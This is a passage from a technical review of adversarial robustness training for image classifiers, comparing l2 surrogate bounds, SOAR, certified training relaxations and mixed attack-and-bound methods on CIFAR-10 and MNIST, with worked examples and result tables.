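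Mohapatra and colleagues report larger certified l∞ radii on CIFAR-10 than Gaussian smoothing had given, but their biggest gains were for l1 perturbations and for l2 perturbations confined to one colour channel. The relative improvement is greatest on images where the top class has only a modest majority, the images that ordinary smoothing certifies least well.

The gradient is hard to estimate precisely enough. With σ = 0.12, p_A = 0.9 and 100,000 noisy copies, each component has a sampling error of about 0.025, while the components of even the steepest gradient possible at that probability average only about 0.026 in size. ‖g‖₁ also adds up the errors from all 3,072 components. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore designed special estimators for the quantities the certificate needs.

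Using further derivatives would enlarge the region again. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that all the derivatives at one image together determine a Gaussian-smoothed classifier completely, so perfect estimates of them would remove the 1/√d barrier. Near-perfect estimates are far from feasible, since even the gradient is hard to estimate.

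## What a large gap means for training

When the true gap is large, training on the l2 surrogate bound trains the network to resist perturbations that no l∞ attacker can make. This is harmful only when the extra robustness conflicts with other training goals, such as accuracy or robustness within the l∞ ball.

### How the bound can pick the wrong network

A linear classifier is enough to show the conflict. Suppose every example has 101 features and equals either μ or −μ, where μ has 1 in its first feature and 0.15 in each of the other hundred. The classifier uses the sign of a score wᵀx to tell the two apart, with w scaled so that μ has a score of 1. An l∞ attacker with radius ε can lower that score by up to ε‖w‖₁, and an l2 attacker with radius r can lower it by up to r‖w‖₂. The table compares the classifier that does best against the l∞ attacker with the one that does best against the l2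 attacker.

| | Best against l∞ attacks | Best against l2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | First feature only | Proportional to μ |
| l∞ change that flips the label | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| l2 change that flips the label | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Norm ratio | 10.0 | 1.13 |

For ε = 0.15, the matched radius is 1.51. An l2 attacker with that radius can fool the first classifier but not the second, so training on the l2 surrogate bound would favor the second. But an l∞ attacker can fool the second classifier with a fifth of the change the first withstands.

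The bound is also nearly tight on the classifier selected using it, but off by a factor of ten on the better one. A small gap after training is therefore weak evidence that the bound was good to train on, because training may have avoided networks where the bound is loose, including the best ones.

For a deep network and small perturbations, the cube adds a penalty of ε‖g‖₁ to the loss, and the matched ball adds ε√d‖g‖₂. The derivative of ‖g‖₁ with respect to a non-zero slope g_i is the sign of g_i, so the first penalty pushes every non-zero slope towards zero with equal force. The derivative of √d‖g‖₂ is g_i divided by the root mean square slope, so the second penalty pushes larger slopes harder. For g = (3, 1, 1, 1), the derivatives are 1, 1, 1 and 1 for ‖g‖₁ and 1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58 for √d‖g‖₂.

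The l1 penalty shrinks every slope by the same amount, so small slopes reach zero first and the gradient becomes sparse. The l2 penalty shrinks every slope by the same fraction, so their relative sizes don't change. Because a network must stay sensitive to some of its input to classify, the l1 penalty favours networks that rely on a few informative pixels, while the l2 penalty favours networks that spread their sensitivity over many.

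Ma and colleagues also trained networks with the ε‖g‖₁ penalty, under the name FOAR (first-order adversarial regularizer). Under targeted APGD-DLR at 8/255, FOAR classified 27.56% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and SOAR 18.25%. But FOAR's accuracy on unperturbed images was 65.84%, compared with 87.95% for SOAR. SOAR also penalises curvature, so the choice of norm may not explain these differences.

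### Images that get too much weight

With two classes, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the margin m is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), the probability of the wrong class. An image's influence on training therefore depends on that probability at the worst perturbation.

Suppose one image has m = −2, and an attacker can raise m by 3 in both the cube and the ball. Its weight is 0.73 in either case. A second image has m = −8, and an attacker can raise m by 3 in the cube but by 9 in the ball. Its weight should be 0.007, because no l∞ attack comes close to changing its label. The l2 surrogate bound gives it 0.73, about 110 times too much, so training weights this safe image as heavily as the vulnerable one.

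### When the correct label changes inside the ball

On MNIST, a network may not be able to make the bound small and still classify digits correctly. At ε = 0.3, the matched l2 radius is 8.4. Adding a white bar of roughly ten pixels by three to a black background can turn a 1 into a 7, and this is an l2 change of only √30 ≈ 5.5. A network with a low loss throughout the l2 ball would therefore have to classify the 7 as a 1. An l∞ attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, so it could only draw the bar in dark grey.

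The conflict also arises between digits that look different. MNIST pixel values average about 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the squared length of an average image is about 88. Pixel values are never negative, so the squared distance between two such images is at most about 176, and the distance at most 13.3. The image halfway between them is at most 6.7 from either one, which puts it inside both balls. If the two images show different digits, every classifier gets the halfway image wrong for at least one of them. The l2 surrogate bounds of the two images must average at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 for any network.

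Networks can largely solve the l∞ task at the same ε. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports a network that is provably correct on 93.98% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. Most of the l2 surrogate bound's looseness here comes from the l2 task itself, and training can limit the bound only by making the network less confident.

This is a form of over-regularisation, in which a penalty restricts the network more than the task requires. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) propose the same mechanism for certified training in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*. They argue that the enlarged set acts like noise in the training data when it crosses the boundary between two classes.

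The problem is probably milder on CIFAR-10. The matched ball at 8/255 is large enough to turn one pixel white, which rarely changes what a photograph shows. The smoothed classifier from the previous section also kept the correct label throughout a slightly larger ball for a quarter of test images.

### Does looseness explain SOAR's weakness at its full radius?

SOAR was trained for ε = 8/255, but it compared best with other methods at smaller radii. Ma and colleagues suggest that a loose upper bound may be the reason. The table shows accuracy under targeted APGD-DLR for SOAR and for ordinary adversarial training, which used the same norm as the attack.

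| Attack radius | Adversarial training | SOAR | SOAR as a share of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 4/255 | 60.11% | 52.64% | 88% |
| l∞, 6/255 | 49.65% | 33.22% | 67% |
| l∞, 8/255 | 38.99% | 18.25% | 47% |
| l2, 0.5 | 58.78% | 52.97% | 90% |
| l2, 1.0 | 42.99% | 16.55% | 38% |
| l2, 1.74 | 22.00% | 0.97% | 4% |

The l2 rows are evidence against the norm-swap part of this explanation. For an l2 attacker with radius 1.74, the matched ball is exactly the set of allowed perturbations, so the swap adds no looseness. If the swap were the main problem, SOAR should do relatively well against this attacker, but its performance drops even faster than in the l∞ ball.

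Looseness also doesn't explain why a network would be weak mainly near the target radius. A bound that overstates the loss at 8/255 is stricter than the attack, so if training brings the bound down, the network should be robust at the full radius and perhaps beyond. If training can't bring it down, the network may be weak, but there is no particular reason for the weakness to appear mainly there.

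Gradient masking, the rival explanation, explains why SOAR looked robust at 8/255, but not why it had so little real robustness there. SOAR's accuracy was higher under APGD with cross-entropy than under targeted APGD-DLR by 11 points at 4/255, 25 points at 6/255 and 35 points at 8/255. For adversarial training, the difference was 2 to 3 points at every radius.

A more direct cause may be that the penalty didn't cover the full radius. SOAR's algorithm first moves each pixel value by up to ε/2 with a one-step attack, then computes the penalty with ε/2 in place of ε. On CIFAR-10, the matched ball for ε/2 has a radius of 0.87. If the random start is unrelated to the gradient, the ball's centre is typically about 0.71 from the original image. It is also about 1.12 from the corner of the full cube that the one-step attack points to, so the ball doesn't reach even that corner. This gap and a quadratic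 approximation that is accurate only near its centre would together favour robustness at small radii. Training SOAR again with the full ε in the penalty would test this.

### Why a loose bound can still train well

The strongest evidence in favour of loose bounds comes from certified training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations and certified it at ε = 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

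| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation gave the best network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation can't give a worse network. On any given network, the tighter relaxation certifies every image that the looser one does, so its best network must be at least as good as the looser one's. hBox is strictly tighter than interval bounds but still did worse, so gradient descent failed to find a network that was at least as good.

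They blame two properties of the tighter relaxations. One is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a single unit, ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 1 for any w up to 1. Writing z for x + w, CROWN replaces ReLU(z) with a line below it, which is 0 if the range of z extends further below zero than above, and z if it extends further above. As w rises past 0, CROWN switches from 0 to z, and the lower bound drops from exactly 1 to about 0. An optimiser trying to raise the bound from just above w = 0 would follow the slope and increase w, although a tiny decrease would restore the bound to 1.

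The other property is sensitivity. Some relaxations respond very non-linearly to changes in the weights, which creates more local minima where training can get stuck. Interval bounds are continuous and much less sensitive.

Balauca and colleagues tested this explanation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths a jump into a slope that gradient descent can follow. The table gives certified accuracy with and without the more efficient of their two smoothing methods. DeepPoly is mathematically the same relaxation as CROWN.

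| Relaxation used in training | Ordinary gradients | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 91.23% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.88% |

With smoothing, the tightest relaxation gave the best network, as the theorem suggests, but it beat ordinary interval training by only 0.65 points. The amount of smoothing also needs careful tuning. On one small network, random changes with a standard deviation of 5·10⁻⁵ removed a bad local minimum. Changes fifty times smaller left it in place, and changes ten times larger flattened the loss almost completely.

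The l2 surrogate bound probably doesn't have the same advantage as interval bounds. The exact maximum over either the l2 ball or the cube changes continuously with the weights, so the l2 ball is no better than the cube here. SOAR's penalty uses slopes at a single point, which can jump in a ReLU network when a change in the weights turns a unit on or off. The l2 ball made SOAR's inner maximum easier to compute, but it doesn't seem to have made the outer minimisation easier. Ma and colleagues had to start from an already trained network and remove its batch normalisation, a standard layer that usually makes training easier. They also had to choose the learning rate carefully, because both clean and robust accuracy could collapse if training went on too long.

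### Certified and adversarial training under both norms

De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared certified training with adversarial training under l∞ and l2 attacks and measured robustness with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method had higher error than adversarial training, by up to 25 percentage points on clean images and up to 15 under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the differences reached 35 and 20 points. The only exception was MNIST with l∞ attacks at ε = 0.1, where the best certified method was more robust.

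The paradox of certified training disappeared in the l2 tests and in the l∞ tests on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. The best method in these cases was Wong and Kolter's, which uses the DeepZ relaxation. DeepZ had the lowest certified accuracy in Jovanović and colleagues' table. Loose bounds therefore don't have a general advantage in training, though they did better on MNIST at the large radius of 0.3, where tight relaxations are hardest to optimise.

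De Bartolomeis and colleagues used very small l2 radii in these tests because certified training produced trivial results at larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the radius was 36/255, or 0.14, a twelfth of the l2 radius matched to an l∞ radius of 8/255. Training on a certified version of the l2 surrogate bound would therefore require a radius far larger than those at which these methods succeeded.

They also tested how the shape of the permitted set matters by letting the attacker move only along one of k random perpendicular directions, up to a fixed distance. Certified training's disadvantage grew with k, reaching 15 points of clean error and 5 points of robust error on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to the larger sets aligning more closely with the shortest path to another class. The larger sets also contained more perturbations, so size may have contributed. If they are right, replacing the cube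 with a ball should increase error most when the extra perturbations lead towards other classes, as they do on MNIST.

### Mixing a bound with attacks

In the best recent methods for ReLU networks, the bound is only part of the training loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* starts with a teacher network trained on PGD attacks. A student network then learns to match, on attacked images, the teacher's outputs on the clean versions. The student's loss also includes an interval bound with a small weight. The table shows results on CIFAR-10.

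| ε | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Attacks only (teacher) | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| 2/255 | Mixed (student) | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 2/255 | Interval bound only | 67.49% | — | 55.99% |
| 8/255 | Attacks only (teacher) | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| 8/255 | Mixed (student) | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | Interval bound only | 48.51% | — | 35.28% |

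The zeros for the teachers mean that a verifier could not prove robustness on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the teachers may be more robust than anyone can prove. They were more accurate than the students on both clean and attacked images. At 8/255, the student's accuracy was 20 points lower on clean images and 5 points lower under AutoAttack, but its robustness could be proved on some images.

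In a test on Tiny ImageNet, lowering the weight on the interval bound from 0.05 to 0.0005 raised clean and AutoAttack accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the bound had too little influence. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* found a similar pattern at 2/255 when it varied how strongly the student had to match the teacher's internal features.

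Mixing helped much less at the larger radius, where certified accuracy rose by only half a point over plain interval training. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tuned four methods in the same way and similarly found that, at 8/255, plain interval training was still among the best choices for higher clean accuracy. The study also found that tuning on the test set, a common practice in this field, had inflated reported results, so small differences between methods deserve some caution.

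### A quadratic bound at the attacked point

The quadratic upper bound from You and Lee (section 4) is loose in a different way, because it overstates the loss at a perturbation the attacker can use.

The second derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the scores form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p contains the class probabilities. In row i, the diagonal entry is p_i(1 − p_i), and the absolute values of the other entries add up to the same amount. By Gershgorin's theorem, the largest eigenvalue is at most the largest value of 2p_i(1 − p_i), which never exceeds ½. The second-order Taylor term halves this bound, so the squared change in the scores is multiplied by ¼.

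Suppose a two-class network has a margin of −5, and the attack finds a perturbation that raises it by 1 but misses one that raises it by 8. If the first perturbation changes the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, the true loss there is 0.018 and the quadratic bound is 0.14. The missed perturbation has a loss of 3.05. The bound is nearly eight times the true loss at the point the attack found, but far below the adversarial loss.

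You and Lee's results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 network fit this limitation, both for the constant bound and for the version that fades it out. FGSM-RS is a fast training method whose attack takes a single gradient-sign step from a random start.

| Attack used in training | Training loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD | Ordinary | 81.53% | 48.33% |
| 10-step PGD | Bound | 80.24% | 49.91% |
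| 10-step PGD | Bound, fading out | 82.78% | 49.02% |
| FGSM-RS | Ordinary | 84.32% | 43.34% |
| FGSM-RS | Bound | 71.13% | 38.48% |
| FGSM-RS | Bound, fading out | 72.90% | 39.31% |

With PGD, the full bound lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised robustness by 1.6 points. Fading the bound out improved both figures over ordinary training, though robustness rose by less than with the full bound. With FGSM-RS, both versions reduced accuracy on clean and attacked images. You and Lee attribute this to FGSM-RS often producing poor or misleading adversarial examples, which lead the bound to smooth the loss in the wrong places.

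They write that every other method became more robust with the bound. That holds for their PGD tests, but AutoAttack accuracy barely changed for FGSM-PGI (48.41% to 48.35%) and FGSM-UAP (47.75% to 47.76%), two fast methods that already start from carefully chosen perturbations. The largest gain, from 37.22% to 41.53%, was for FGSM-CKPT, the least robust method in the comparison.

### What to do about a large gap

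The simplest response is to shrink the l2 ball. For a linear function, dividing the matched radius by the norm ratio makes the maximum rise in loss the same for the ball and the cube. With Gaussian slopes on CIFAR-10, this reduces the radius from 1.74 to 1.39. The gradient is already available during training, so each image can have its own radius.

Shrinking the l2 ball loses the guarantee, because every corner of the cube is then outside it. A ball of radius 1.39 contains the cube only up to ε = 6.4/255, so the maximum loss over the ball is no longer a guaranteed upper bound at ε = 8/255. The formula also ignores curvature. If the loss curves along a direction whose entries are closer in size than the gradient's, the maximum over the smaller ball can understate the rise in loss.

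A set that fits the cube better keeps the upper bound valid. The ellipsoids from section 2 do this, at the cost of choosing their weights for each image. For SOAR's quadratic approximation, there is a cheaper option. The slope and curvature terms can each have their own maximum, which gives

L + ε‖g‖₁ + ½dε²λ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Ma and colleagues considered separate terms but used the l2 ball for both, with √d·ε‖g‖₂ for the slope. They decided against it because the two terms usually reach their maxima in different directions, which makes the sum too large. Using ε‖g‖₁ removes all the looseness from the slope term and needs no extra gradients. Since this bound and the joint maximum over the l2 ball are both valid for the approximation, a training method could compute both and use the smaller. Nobody seems to have tried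 it.

Training can also start with the l2 surrogate bound and move gradually to the loss from an l∞ attack. You and Lee's results give some support for phasing out a pessimistic loss, but their bound didn't require robustness outside the permitted set. An l2 bound might push the network early on towards features that are hard to unlearn later. Whoever tries this should choose the schedule by accuracy under strong l∞ attacks on separate validation images, because the size of the gap doesn't show which network is better.

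For most purposes, it's better to drop the l2 ball and train on l∞ attacks directly. In Ma and colleagues' tests, adversarial training was more than twice as accurate as SOAR under targeted APGD-DLR at 8/255, although its clean accuracy was 7 points lower. It was also faster, taking 19 minutes per pass through the training data for a large network with 10-step PGD, compared with 26.5 minutes for SOAR. The finished network still needs testing with stronger and more varied attacks than the one used in training.

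The main reason to accept the drawbacks of an upper bound is to get a certificate, which a Taylor expansion over the l2 ball doesn't provide. Linear relaxation does provide one, and it bounds the loss over the l∞ cube as easily as over the l2 ball, so there is no need to replace the cube with the ball.
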